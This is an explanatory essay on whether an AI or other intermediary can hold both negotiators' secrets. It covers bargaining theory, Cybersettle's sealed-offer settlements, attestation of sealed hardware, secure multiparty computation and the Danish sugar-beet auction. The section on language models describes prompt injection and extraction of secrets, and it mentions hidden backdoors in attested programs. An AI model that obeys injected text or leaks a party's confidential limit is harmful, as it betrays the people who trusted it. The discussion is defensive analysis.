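# Can an AI Serve as a Trusted Intermediary Holding Both Sides' Secrets?

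## The problem: one party that knows both sides' limits

A trusted intermediary in a negotiation is a person, program or model that receives private information from both sides and returns a result to them. Brokers and mediators do this work today, and some researchers have proposed using AI language models for it. Negotiators might want an intermediary because each side has reason to hide its limit from the other. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 300 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to 900. A buyer who knew the seller's limit would offer 310, and a seller who knew the buyer's limit would hold out for 890.

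Economists call such a limit a reservation value. It is the worst deal a party would still accept, such as a buyer's highest price or a seller's lowest, and it usually depends on what the party could get elsewhere. The range between the two limits, here 300 to 900, is the bargaining zone. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no sale. The total gain is 600 at any of these prices, so the two sides are bargaining only over how to split it. If the seller's lowest price is above the buyer's highest, the zone is empty and negotiating should not produce a sale.

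Many negotiations cover more than a price. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions patent portfolios, international agreements, and labour contracts that set wages, benefits and working conditions together. In such negotiations, concealment can waste value even when the parties reach an agreement. An employee who would give up some pay for shorter hours may not say so, for fear of seeming willing to work for less, and the employer who would have welcomed the swap never proposes it.

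### Why concealment loses deals

With 600 to share, the machine will probably be sold. A deal is more likely to fail when there is less to share. Suppose the seller's true limit is 500 and the buyer's is 600. The seller asks for 650 and the buyer offers 450, both hoping for a better price, and each takes the other's figure for a real limit. They walk away from a deal worth 100 to them combined. Neither was foolish to risk losing the sale for a chance at better terms.

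No set of bargaining rules removes this loss entirely, as the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. They considered one buyer, one seller and one object. Each trader knows his own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw from a known range, and the two ranges overlap. They then looked for a scheme with these properties:

- honest reporting is each trader's best policy, provided the other is honest too
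- neither trader expects to lose by taking part
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

No scheme has all of these properties unless an outsider puts in money. In the paper's worked example, scaled to this sale, each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1,000. The best achievable scheme then produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 250, so the 300 and 900 pair trades but the 500 and 600 pair does not. The traders miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the small ones and carry only about 16 per cent of the possible gain. For every worthwhile deal to go through, an outsider would have to put in about 167 per negotiation, which is as much as the average negotiation could yield.

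The proof requires valuations that are spread over each party's entire range. If the seller's valuation can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

The theorem matters here because its scheme already includes an intermediary. Both traders report in confidence to a coordinator or broker, who decides whether the object is sold and what the buyer pays. Even perfect secrecy does not make the traders honest, because their reports still affect the price. If the rule is to split the difference and the buyer reports 900, a seller who reports 500 instead of 300 raises the price from 600 to 700.

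A confidential intermediary can match the best result that bargaining can achieve. For any procedure of offers and counter-offers that both sides would play rationally, an intermediary could ask each side for its true valuation, work out the moves each would have made, and announce the resulting outcome. Neither side gains by lying, because the intermediary already chooses the moves that best serve each side given its true valuation. Economists call this the revelation principle. Real haggling, with its bluffs and walkouts, may do much worse than the rational play in the model, and an intermediary might recover that shortfall. But the argument assumes that the reports stay confidential. A buyer who suspects the intermediary of passing its valuation to the seller has good reason to understate it.

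### What an ideal intermediary would do

In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) describes the perfect third party as a deity on everybody's side. All parties send the deity their inputs, and the deity computes the result and returns it without leakage, meaning that no party learns more about another's input than they can infer from the result and their own input.

In the sale, the two sides would first agree on a rule, for instance that the price is the midpoint of their numbers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Given 300 from the seller and 900 from the buyer, the intermediary returns 600. If the buyer's number is lower than the seller's, it returns "no deal" without revealing how far apart they were. In either case, it then erases both numbers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement statelessness.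 An intermediary that retains nothing cannot leak the numbers later or use them to treat a returning customer differently. The price itself still reveals some information, even if the intermediary discloses nothing else.

Szabo observed that economists assume a trusted intermediary exists to operate their schemes. He wanted to replace it with secure multiparty computation, cryptography that lets parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to anyone. He acknowledged that such a protocol does only what its algorithm specifies, so it cannot replace a human third party who contributes insight. An algorithm can compare 300 with 900, but judging whether two firms' unpublished research plans overlap enough to justify a joint venture takes insight that nobody can write down as a formula. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable machine learning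 model could act as the third party for such loosely defined tasks, working over unstructured material on instructions in ordinary language.

### Four kinds of trust

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one computer can give another evidence of its state. It distinguishes trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the thing being trusted. The buyer and the seller must decide whether to trust an intermediary in four respects, and it may deserve trust in one but not in another.

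Both sides must trust that the intermediary followed the rule. If it announces 700 when the midpoint is 600, the buyer cannot detect the error, because the seller's limit of 300 is secret.

They must trust that the other side cannot extract the secret. The seller also uses the system and chooses his own inputs. If he can run the comparison repeatedly with different asking prices, the answers alone will bring him close to 900, even though the program works as designed. An intermediary that converses in ordinary language gives him far more ways to extract the secret than one that accepts a single number.

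The operator, who runs the computer, is a separate worry. On an ordinary machine, the administrator can inspect the memory and copy the logs, so keeping the buyer's limit of 900 secret depends on that person's honesty and on the machine's security against intruders.

The last kind of trust is neutrality, which means that the intermediary applies the agreed rule without favouring either side. Under the midpoint rule, this adds little to the first kind of trust, because the rule fixes the price. But if the rule is "propose a fair price", 450 and 750 are both defensible answers, and an intermediary that habitually proposes prices near 750 favours sellers without breaking its instructions. An intermediary may also have its own interests. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyse a broker who designs the trading scheme to maximise his own profit.

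### How a language model receives text

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It builds its reply by adding one token and repeating the process on the longer sequence.

Suppose such a model mediates the sale. The operator writes a system prompt, which is text the model receives before any user's message. It describes the midpoint rule and forbids the model to disclose either side's number. The buyer's message, which includes the 900, comes next, followed by the seller's message and perhaps an engineer's report on the machine's condition. Software joins all of this into one sequence, with special tokens marking where the operator's text ends and a user's begins. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that these markers differ considerably between model families. Some models have no separate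 place for a system prompt. For those models, *PORTS* (2026) explains, the operator's text goes in front of the user's.

A language model receives the secret, the order to keep it, and the words of the person who wants it as one stream. A conventional program that calculates the midpoint between two limits can treat the seller's entry only as a number, but a language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, only the next token. *ASIDE* (2025), a proposal for redesigning models to separate the two, traces the problem to the embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents each token. It notes that an ordinary model uses the same embedding for a word whether the word belongs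 to a command or to a document the model is examining.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could command the switch by whistling the right tone. Telephone companies fixed the flaw in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

Developers of language models have so far relied mostly on training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which each instruction's authority depends on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and the model should give priority to instructions with higher authority. The model learns to do this through training, which David C counts among the attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. The two kinds of failure that matter most for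 an intermediary are prompt injection, in which text from a user or document makes a model follow it instead of its original instructions, and extraction, in which someone gets a model to reveal information it was told to keep secret. An operator can also add an output constraint, a rule enforced outside the model that limits what may be released, for example to "yes" or "no".

### Sealed hardware and remote attestation

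None of this stops the operator from reading the whole sequence on an ordinary computer. Hardware makers offer a partial solution called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how the processor isolates the program in the TEE from all other software, including the operating system, and also encrypts the program's memory and guards it against alteration. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their processors, and newer versions extend to the graphics chips that run large models.

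From a distance, a user cannot tell a TEE from an ordinary server whose owner merely claims to have one. Remote attestation closes that gap: it is a signed statement from the hardware saying which program is running inside the TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, thought it important enough to write into its definition of confidential computing at the end of 2022, according to Fernandez (2023), in *Why is Attestation Required for Confidential Computing?*

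For the buyer in the sale it would work as follows. When the intermediary program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The buyer's computer sends a nonce, a random number that it has just generated for this one request. The hardware signs the two together with a secret key that never leaves the chip:

signature = Sign(secret key; Hash(program), nonce)

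The buyer's computer then checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the hash matches the reference value, which is the hash of the program both sides agreed to use. It sends the 900 only if all three checks pass, and it does so over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

The nonce stops the operator from recording a valid signature from the honest program, loading a different program, and replaying the recording to every later customer. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a matching nonce shows that the hardware signed after the request went out. The buyer still depends on the manufacturer, because anyone who obtains a signing key from the factory or the chip can forge the whole statement.

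Even a genuine attestation only identifies a program, and does not show that the program is good. If the intermediary program secretly forwards the buyer's limit to the seller, the hardware still hashes the program and signs the hash. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks left to the user. Somebody has to read the source code and find it acceptable, then compile it independently and confirm that the result matches the attested program bit for bit. A timestamp that the compiler writes into the file is enough to prevent a match. A few competent people can do these checks and publish the reference value for everyone else.

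If the developer keeps the program secret, outsiders cannot check it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that they learn only that something with a certain hash is running, and must take the developer's word for what it does, including whether it contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A language model is harder to check because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Even if the file of weights is hashed and published, a person can't tell from reading it how the model will respond when a seller asks for the buyer's limit.

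## Sealed offers: what the agreed price gives away

The simplest machine intermediary takes one sealed number from each side and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, announces the midpoint as the price. It reads no text and exercises no judgement, so neither side can sway it with arguments. Cybersettle, a New York service for settling insurance claims, began offering this kind of intermediary online in 1998. Two former trial lawyers started the service, according to LawNext (2016), a legal technology site.

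### Cybersettle's three rounds

In a Cybersettle dispute, an injured person had a claim and an insurer was willing to pay something, but they disagreed only about how much. The insurer is like the buyer in the machine sale, and the claimant is like the seller.

The company's patent, Burchetta and Brofman (2001), *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, sets out the procedure. The insurer enters up to three offers, one for each round. The claimant's attorney agrees in advance to accept any settlement the system produces, then enters three demands without seeing the offers. The computer compares each demand with the offer for the same round. After each round it reports the settlement or says that there is none, and it permanently deletes any pair that failed. The computer receives no information about the accident, the injuries or the law.

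The parties agree on the settlement rule beforehand. In the patent's preferred version it works like this:

- If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the insurer pays the demand.
- If the offer is lower but reaches an agreed percentage of the demand, such as 70 or 80 per cent, the insurer pays the midpoint.
- If the offer misses that percentage but the gap is less than an agreed sum, such as $5,000, the insurer also pays the midpoint.

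One of the patent's examples uses the 80 per cent threshold:

| Round | Insurer's offer | Claimant's demand | Offer as a share of demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40,000 | $200,000 | 20 per cent | No deal |
| Second | $60,000 | $150,000 | 40 per cent | No deal |
| Third | $80,000 | $100,000 | 80 per cent | Insurer pays $90,000 |

Under this rule, the two sides can settle even when the offer is below the demand, so an insurer may have to pay more than it offered. The patent includes a calculator to warn insurers of this. With a 70 per cent threshold, an insurer that offers $70,000 may have to pay $85,000, because a demand of $100,000 would trigger a settlement at the midpoint. An insurer that will pay no more than $70,000 can offer only about $57,600. The live service seems to have used a simpler rule. Pinsent Masons' *On-line mediator settles $12.5 million dispute* describes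 a settlement at the midpoint whenever the offer exceeded the demand.

Both sides had to trust the company to keep their offers secret. The patent lets authorised administrators review, modify and delete cases, and users had no way to confirm that the computer had erased a failed offer. The design also was not stateless in the sense that Shumailov and colleagues recommend, because it keeps settlement amounts in a database that later users can search by court, place or insurer. An attorney could look up what an insurer had paid in similar cases before making a demand.

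The service was widely used. Claims Journal's *Cybersettle Reaches 100,000th Transaction* (2004) reports that claimants' attorneys were responding to almost half of the offers initiated by insurers and other opponents. PropertyCasualty360's *Cybersettle Launches New Settlement System* (2007) reports that by April 2007 the company had handled over 160,000 transactions and more than $1 billion in settlements. The Civil Justice Council's *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015), by an advisory group to the courts of England and Wales, repeats further claims without vouching for them. One is that the company had since handled over 200,000 cases worth more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 each. Another is that New York City, which had a backlog of 40,000 injury claims, submitted more than 1,200 of them and settled 66 per cent within 30 days.

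The Civil Justice Council notes that some competitors closed when Cybersettle obtained its patent. Cybersettle sued another competitor, the National Arbitration Forum, and won at first, but a US appeals court threw out the judgment and sent the case back (Bryson, 2007). By February 2015 the Council's advisory group could not tell whether Cybersettle was still operating, although a new service had started under its licence the year before. In April 2016 LawNext found only a maintenance notice on Cybersettle's website, which had been there for at least three months.

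### Working back from the price

Burchetta and Brofman claim a method of reporting the payment "without ever informing" a party of the other's figure. The software does withhold that figure, but either party can calculate it because the price is the midpoint of the demand and the offer. In the patent's example, the claimant's attorney demanded $100,000 and learns that the case has settled for $90,000, so the insurer's offer must have been 2 × 90,000 − 100,000, or $80,000. The insurer can calculate the $100,000 demand in the same way.

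Each side works this out from only the agreed result and its own input, so it is not leakage in the strict sense. Better security would not prevent it, because a cryptographic protocol that compared the offers without an intermediary would return the same price. Only a different pricing rule would help. If the insurer pays the claimant's demand, for instance, the claimant learns only that the insurer's offer was at least that high, but the insurer learns the demand exactly.

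What the attorney recovers is an offer, and the insurer's true limit may be higher. How much higher depends on how people bid in such a system, a question that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed for one buyer and one seller who submit sealed offers. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the solution for a simple case. The buyer's valuation v and the seller's valuation c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a sale takes place at the midpoint if the bid exceeds the ask. In the most efficient equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither trader would gain by departing alone, they bid as follows:

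buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If 1 stands for 1,000, the machine sale has v = 0.9 and c = 0.3. The buyer bids 0.683, the seller asks 0.45, and the price is 0.567, or 567 for the machine.

The seller can now double the price, 0.567, and subtract his own ask, 0.45, to get the buyer's bid, 0.683. He then reverses the buyer's formula by subtracting 1/12 and multiplying by 3/2 to get 0.9, the buyer's exact limit, even though the intermediary never disclosed it. The buyer can use the same steps to work out that the seller would have accepted 0.3.

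Real traders don't follow these formulas precisely, so a real seller would recover the bid exactly but the limit only roughly. Still, according to Chatterjee and Samuelson's abstract, each side's offer rises with its reservation price, so a higher bid suggests a higher limit. An attorney who has settled many claims against one insurer could learn how far below its limit that insurer usually bids. The disclosure comes too late to change the current sale, but it matters if the two sides will negotiate again.

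A price fixed in advance would reveal much less. Suppose the intermediary announces a price of 500 and asks each side privately whether it accepts. If the machine sells, the seller learns only that the buyer values it at 500 or more. Neither side has a reason to lie, because its answer cannot change the price. With valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, this rule captures 75 per cent of the possible gain from trade, while the midpoint rule captures about 84 per cent. The midpoint rule captures more because its price depends on the offers, which is also why each side can work out the other's offer from the price.

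### Why sealed offers are not honest offers

A seller who values the machine at 300 asks for 450 even though the buyer will never see a failed ask. If buyers follow their formula, their bids range evenly from 83 to 750. Raising the ask slightly brings in half of the increase whenever the bid is still high enough, because the price is a midpoint. It also loses the sale, and the whole profit on it, whenever the bid lay between the old ask and the new one. For a seller with valuation c and ask a, the two effects balance when

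a − c = (750 − a) / 2

With c at 300, this gives an ask of 450. An honest ask of 300 would result in a sale 67.5 per cent of the time and an average profit of about 76 per negotiation. Asking 450 lowers the chance of a sale to 45 per cent but raises the average profit to about 101. The seller therefore has an incentive to overstate his number even if it is kept secret.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no other design can remove it without missing some worthwhile sales or drawing on outside money. The theorem also assumes that the two valuations are independent and that the traders are risk-neutral.

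Ausubel and colleagues begin their proof with the cost of getting both traders to report truthfully. To make a trader honest whatever the other side does, the intermediary can give him the entire gain from the deal, so that he does best when the total gain is largest. In the machine sale, the buyer would pay 300, the seller would receive 900, and the intermediary would have to supply the other 600. Averaged over all negotiations, this shortfall is the subsidy of about 167 mentioned earlier. The intermediary cannot recover it through entry fees, because a participant will stay away if the fee exceeds what he expects to gain. A seller who values the machine at 1,000 expects to gain nothing, and so does a buyer who values it at 0, so the fee has to be zero. Any other honest scheme that produced every worthwhile sale would give the traders the same expected payoffs apart from a fixed sum, so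 it could not close the gap.

When valuations are evenly spread, the sealed-offer machine already reaches the best result the theorem allows, the 84 per cent, so no cleverer intermediary could improve on it while the conditions hold. More rounds would not help, because the theorem also covers bargaining over time, where the loss may take the form of delay. In a single market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, adding traders shrinks the loss roughly with the square of the number on each side, so ten on each side would lose something like a hundredth as much as one. Efficient trade may also be possible when the two valuations are correlated.

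The 84 per cent depends on the traders accepting "no deal" as final. In the first section's example, the seller at 500 asks 583, the buyer at 600 bids 483, and the machine reports no sale. If it then published the failed offers, both could work out that a deal worth 100 was available, and they would reopen talks. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that this would happen in 7 of every 32 negotiations. Traders who expected a second chance would bid differently from the start, and the formulas would no longer describe their offers. Deleting failed offers, as Cybersettle undertook to do, therefore protects the procedure as well as the parties. With the offers deleted, the seller learns only that the buyer's valuation is below 750, so from his position there is a one-in-three chance that a worthwhile deal exists.

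### Asking again and again

A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a seller who gets enough of them can work out the buyer's bid nearly exactly. Suppose bids range from 0 to 1,000, the buyer leaves a sealed bid of 683 with the machine, and the seller may test any ask against it without committing to it. He tries 500 and gets a yes, then 750 and gets a no, then 625 and gets a yes. Each answer halves the range of possible bids, so after n answers the range is 1,000/2ⁿ wide. Three answers narrow it to 125, and ten narrow it to less than 1.

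On Cybersettle a yes was binding, which made this kind of search costly. A claimant could not test a low demand and then withdraw it once it was accepted. But he could start high and come down in small steps. If the insurer's offer did not change and the rounds were unlimited, the first yes would come when the demand had just reached the offer, and the claimant would take nearly all of the bargaining zone. An insurer that foresaw this would start low and raise its offer slowly, and the two would be haggling again.

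With only three rounds, the claimant has to come down in large steps and risk missing a settlement. Each demand also meets a different offer, so a refusal in the first round reveals little about the offer in the third. It still reveals something about the first offer. When the machine rejects a demand of $200,000 under the 80 per cent rule, the attorney knows that offer was below $160,000. Burchetta and Brofman say the limits of three rounds and about thirty days are meant to encourage prompt action, and they do not mention leakage. A later patent, Burchetta and Brofman (2005), adds a "power round" when the normal rounds fail.

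A cap on rounds does little if the parties can start again. In 2003 Cybersettle announced the online settlement of a $12.5 million lawsuit. According to Pinsent Masons, the first three rounds failed, the parties resubmitted the case twice the next day, and it settled on the third attempt, less than 24 hours after the process began. Resubmitting allowed up to nine comparisons instead of three.

SmartsettleONE, a later blind-bidding tool, drops the cap and lets each party move a flag along a slider any number of times. The Law Gazette reports that it settled a dispute over about £2,000 in unpaid course fees within an hour of its first use, after a telephone mediation had failed. The software also models both sides' bidding tactics and priorities and nudges the parties towards agreement. Users therefore have to trust its neutrality, which is hardly an issue with a machine that only calculates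 a midpoint.

### What a human mediator adds

Sealed numbers are of little use when one side knows something about the goods that the other needs to know. Suppose a machine is always worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller, so every sale would be worthwhile, but only the seller knows its condition. Suppose also that sellers' valuations are spread evenly from zero upward. At a price of 600, only sellers with valuations up to 600 would accept, so the buyer would pay 600 for a machine worth 450 to him on average. The buyer would lose on average at every other price too. Ausubel and colleagues show that with evenly spread valuations, no voluntary procedure produces any trade unless the buyer's valuation is at least twice the seller's. An intermediary that could inspect the machine and credibly report its condition would remove the obstacle.

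Human mediators do supply information of this kind. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) describes two services that a mediator provides. She meets each side in private and passes on some of what she learns. She also gives each side an expert view of what its case is worth, drawing partly on earlier mediations that never became public. The paper's example is the litigation against Bayer over the weedkiller Roundup. In 2019 a US judge appointed the mediator Ken Feinberg to help settle the claims of more than 13,000 plaintiffs. The legal questions were new, so the parties could not be sure what a settlement was worth to them.

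A mediator who only collected each side's limit in confidence would face the same dishonest reports as the coordinator in the theorem. Gottardi and Mezzetti avoid the theorem's result by changing one of its conditions. In their model, neither side knows its own valuation at the start, and the mediator controls how quickly each side learns it. She never learns the valuations.

In the machine sale, the procedure starts with a posted price of 500. Both valuations could lie anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and the mediator narrows this range from both ends at once. As the range narrows, each party learns privately whether its own valuation is at the bottom, at the top, or inside. When the range has shrunk to 100 to 900, the buyer learns that her valuation is 900, so she stops the process and buys at 500. The seller's valuation is still inside the range and therefore below hers, so the sale is worthwhile.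 If the first valuation to reach an end is instead a buyer's at the bottom or a seller's at the top, that party stops the process and there is no sale.

Neither side gains by stopping early. A buyer who has not yet discovered her valuation expects it to be 500, equal to the price, so she would gain nothing on average by buying immediately. If she waits, she might make a profitable purchase. Every worthwhile sale goes through, compared with 56 per cent under sealed offers.

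This result requires both parties to commit themselves before they know their own valuations. Suppose the machine is worth 550 to the seller and 650 to the buyer. The buyer stops when the range is 350 to 650 and buys at 500. The sale creates a gain of 100, but the seller sells the machine for 50 less than it was worth to him. His expected valuation at the time was 500, so he had no reason to object, and he may discover the loss only later.

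The mediator in this version tells each side only about its own valuation. Even so, a seller who knows the schedule can infer from when the buyer stopped that her valuation was 900. Gottardi and Mezzetti describe a quicker version in which the mediator passes information from one side to the other. The seller learns his full valuation and reports it, for example as 300. The mediator then lets the buyer learn only whether her valuation is above or below 300, and sets the price at the average valuation of all buyers above 300, which is 650. This is the only pricing rule that keeps the seller honest, and it gives him the whole expected gain. But a buyer who knows the rule can work out from the price of 650 that his valuation is 300.

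The quick version fails if the buyer has even a faint idea of her valuation beforehand, because a buyer who suspects it is low will refuse to pay 650. The gradual version works with some prior knowledge, up to a limit. If both traders know their valuations exactly, as in the original machine sale, the mediator has nothing to reveal to them and the theorem applies in full.

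## Secure multiparty computation: comparing secrets without an intermediary

Cybersettle's users had to trust the company that ran the computer. Secure multiparty computation removes the need for such a company. The buyer and seller exchange encrypted messages directly, and at the end both know whether the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's, though neither has shown their number to anyone.

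The idea comes from Yao (1982), in *Protocols for Secure Computations*. He imagined two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth, and he gave a protocol for fortunes of up to ten million. One application he listed was the sale of a house. Alice and Bob each choose a negotiating strategy from a numbered list, and a function maps each pair of strategies to an outcome, such as a price or no deal. The protocol computes the outcome, and neither learns more about the other's strategy than the outcome implies.

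The amount of data in this first protocol grows in proportion to the range of possible numbers, which makes it impractical for prices in dollars. Yao also proved that a more efficient protocol exists for any yes-or-no question that a small circuit can answer, with the work roughly proportional to the size of the circuit. The best-known method of this kind is the garbled circuit. Yao never published it himself, according to Snyder, who wrote an overview of it.

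### One comparison, gate by gate

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits (binary digits) and returns one. In binary, the buyer's 900 is 1110000100 and the seller's 300 is 0100101100. A circuit can compare them digit by digit from the right while keeping one running bit, which starts at 1. The running bit stays the same if the two digits are equal and takes the value of the buyer's digit if they differ. After the leftmost digit, a 1 means that the buyer's number is at least as high as the seller's. Each of the ten positions needs four gates, so the whole comparison takes 40.

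Garbling hides the bits that pass through these gates. One party, here the seller, prepares the circuit and the other evaluates it. For example, suppose a single gate returns 1 if the buyer's bit is at least as high as the seller's.

The seller first invents two long random strings, called labels, for each of the buyer's bit, his own bit and the result. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only he knows which is which. Call them B0 and B1 for the buyer's bit, S0 and S1 for his own, and R0 and R1 for the result. He then encrypts the correct result label for each combination of inputs:

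| Buyer's bit | Seller's bit | Result | Encrypted entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | R1, locked with B0 and S0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | R0, locked with B0 and S1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | R1, locked with B1 and S0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | R1, locked with B1 and S1 |

He shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to the buyer without the other columns. He also sends the label for his own bit, say S0. The label is a random string, so she cannot tell whether it means 0 or 1.

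The buyer still needs the label for her own bit. If she asked for B1, the seller would learn that her bit is 1. If he sent both labels, she could unlock two entries and test the result for the other bit. Oblivious transfer prevents both problems. In a simple version, the buyer sends two public keys but has the matching private key for only one of them. The seller encrypts B0 with the first key and B1 with the second, and sends her both. She can decrypt only the label she needs, and he cannot tell which one that was.

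The buyer can use B1 and S0 to unlock exactly one entry, which contains R1. In the full circuit, this label would help to unlock an entry in the next gate, and she would continue through all 40 gates. She never learns what the intermediate labels mean. For the last gate only, the seller tells her which label means "yes" and which means "no". She reads the answer and tells him.

The 40 tables take up a few kilobytes, and an ordinary computer processes them in a fraction of a second. The buyer cannot rerun the circuit with 800 instead of 900, because she holds labels only for the digits of 900. The seller has to prepare a new circuit for each comparison, so he can count the attempts and refuse further ones. Neither party can search for the other's number through repeated comparisons without the other's cooperation each time.

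### What the two sides can rely on

If both sides follow the protocol, neither learns anything beyond the answer and what the answer implies, which is what Szabo asked of his ideal third party. The guarantee assumes that nobody can break the encryption in a reasonable time and that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they carry out every step correctly but may study everything they receive.

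A malicious party does not follow the protocol correctly. The seller could garble a different circuit, for instance one that returns the leading digit of the buyer's number, and the buyer would see only random-looking tables. To guard against this, the buyer can ask for many garbled copies, pick some at random to check, and make the seller reveal all the labels in those. They use the remaining copies for the real comparison. Yao proved that a protocol can keep the chance of undetected cheating below any level the parties choose without making either of them reveal a number, though this takes more work. The buyer can also cheat in the last step of the simple protocol, because she learns the answer first and can lie about it or leave without sharing it.

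Yao pointed out that no protocol can stop a party from entering a false number. The seller has the same reason to overstate his limit as he had with Cybersettle, and a midpoint price still reveals each side's number to the other.

### Blind negotiation

In *Ideal electronic negotiations* (1997), a patent application, the cryptographer Silvio Micali adapted these methods to bargaining over a price, with online shopping in mind. A distant shopper with no intention of buying could negotiate with a car dealer just to find out the dealer's true price, then sell that information to others.

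In what Micali calls a blind negotiation, the seller and the buyer each enter a reservation price. If the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, both are bound to trade at a price set by an agreed formula. Otherwise, each receives a proof that no deal was possible, which does not reveal the other's price. Because a match is binding, a buyer who enters a price only out of curiosity risks having to buy. Micali defines a reservation price as one at which a party is willing to trade now, so he does not assume that it is the party's true limit.

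Most of his versions use trustees, who help with the comparison but should not learn the prices. The version with a single trustee works as follows:

1. The buyer and the seller generate a secret code for each possible price, which the trustee cannot reproduce.
2. The buyer sends the trustee the code for her own price.
3. The seller sends a shuffled list with one entry for each possible price. The entry is the true code if he would accept that price and a random decoy if he would not.
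4. The trustee announces a deal if the buyer's code appears in the seller's list.

The trustee cannot tell what price a code stands for or how many entries are decoys. But the buyer knows the codes, so a trustee who passed her the list would reveal the seller's price. The scheme is safe only if the trustee does not collude with either side. In another version, the parties split each price into shares and give them to several trustees, so that only a large enough group of trustees could reconstruct it. A third version involves the trustee only if one party stops cooperating halfway, which addresses the risk that the buyer learns the answer first and leaves before the seller learns it.

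Micali also considered a party who suspects the trustee of falsely announcing "no deal". The buyer may demand that the trustee open both sides' entries. If the announcement was correct, she may have to buy at the seller's price or pay a fine, which deters her from complaining just to learn his price.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

The first large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation was on 14 January 2008, in an auction where Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beets. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who helped build the auction, describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*.

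Several thousand farmers in Denmark grew sugar beets, and all of them sold to Danisco, the country's only processor. Their contracts gave them the right and the obligation to deliver a certain amount. When the European Union sharply reduced its support for the crop, production needed to move to the farms where it was most profitable. Farmers could already sell contracts to one another, but few did. The industry decided on a nationwide double auction, in which buyers state how much they would buy at each possible price and sellers state how much they would sell. The auctioneer adds up supply and demand and finds the price at which they match.

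It was difficult to choose an auctioneer. A farmer's bids reveal his productivity and finances, and Danisco could have used that information against farmers while renegotiating their contracts, including the price it paid for beets. Even if it never did, farmers who feared this might have bid differently and distorted the result. But Danisco had to be involved, because it administered the contract quantities and some farmers had pledged their contracts to it as security for debts. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive, and the parties would still have had to agree on its security rules.

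Danisco, the growers' association DKS and a research project called SIMAP therefore acted as the auctioneer together. Each ran one computer, and no bid ever existed in readable form on any of them. They used secret sharing, which works differently from garbled circuits. Suppose a farmer wants to sell 40 units at a certain price. His software picks a random number, say 7, and draws a line that starts at 40 and rises by 7 at each step. The three computers get the next three points on the line:

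47, 54, 61

Any two points determine the line and therefore the 40, but one point alone reveals nothing, because the rise could have been any number. The real system does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that even the size of a share reveals nothing about the quantity. If a second farmer's 25 units become 37, 49 and 61, each computer can add the two shares it holds, which gives 84, 103 and 122. These sums lie on a line that starts at 65, the correct total, so the computers have added the two quantities without either being revealed to them.

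Comparing total demand with total supply takes more work. The computers add a large random number, which none of them knows, to the difference between the totals. They reveal only this masked figure and use shares of the random number's digits to work out which total is larger. The system could find the right price among 4,000 possible prices with about 12 comparisons, because each comparison halved the range. Revealing each result did no harm, because anyone who knew the final price could infer all of them.

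1,229 farmers took part, and the input was about nine million numbers. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation started the computation by plugging in a USB stick with a secret key and typing a password. The computation ran on three ordinary laptops. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that it took about thirty minutes. When Bogetoft and colleagues timed the same set-up with random bids, they found that with 500 or more farmers, decrypting the shares took most of the time, not the comparisons. The auction moved production rights for about 25,000 tons of beets to new owners, and the organisers had run it again by the time the paper appeared.

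The bids stayed secret only as long as no two of the three organisations pooled their shares, which would have let them reconstruct every bid. The design also assumed that all three were semi-honest. None of them seriously suspected the others of attacking the system, and none wanted the responsibility of storing the bids. The builders left out protection against malicious bidders, who would have had to reverse-engineer the bidding software to gain anything. These assumptions were reasonable for a processor and a growers' association with opposed interests and a third party between them. Two hostile firms might not find a third party that both trust never to side with the other.

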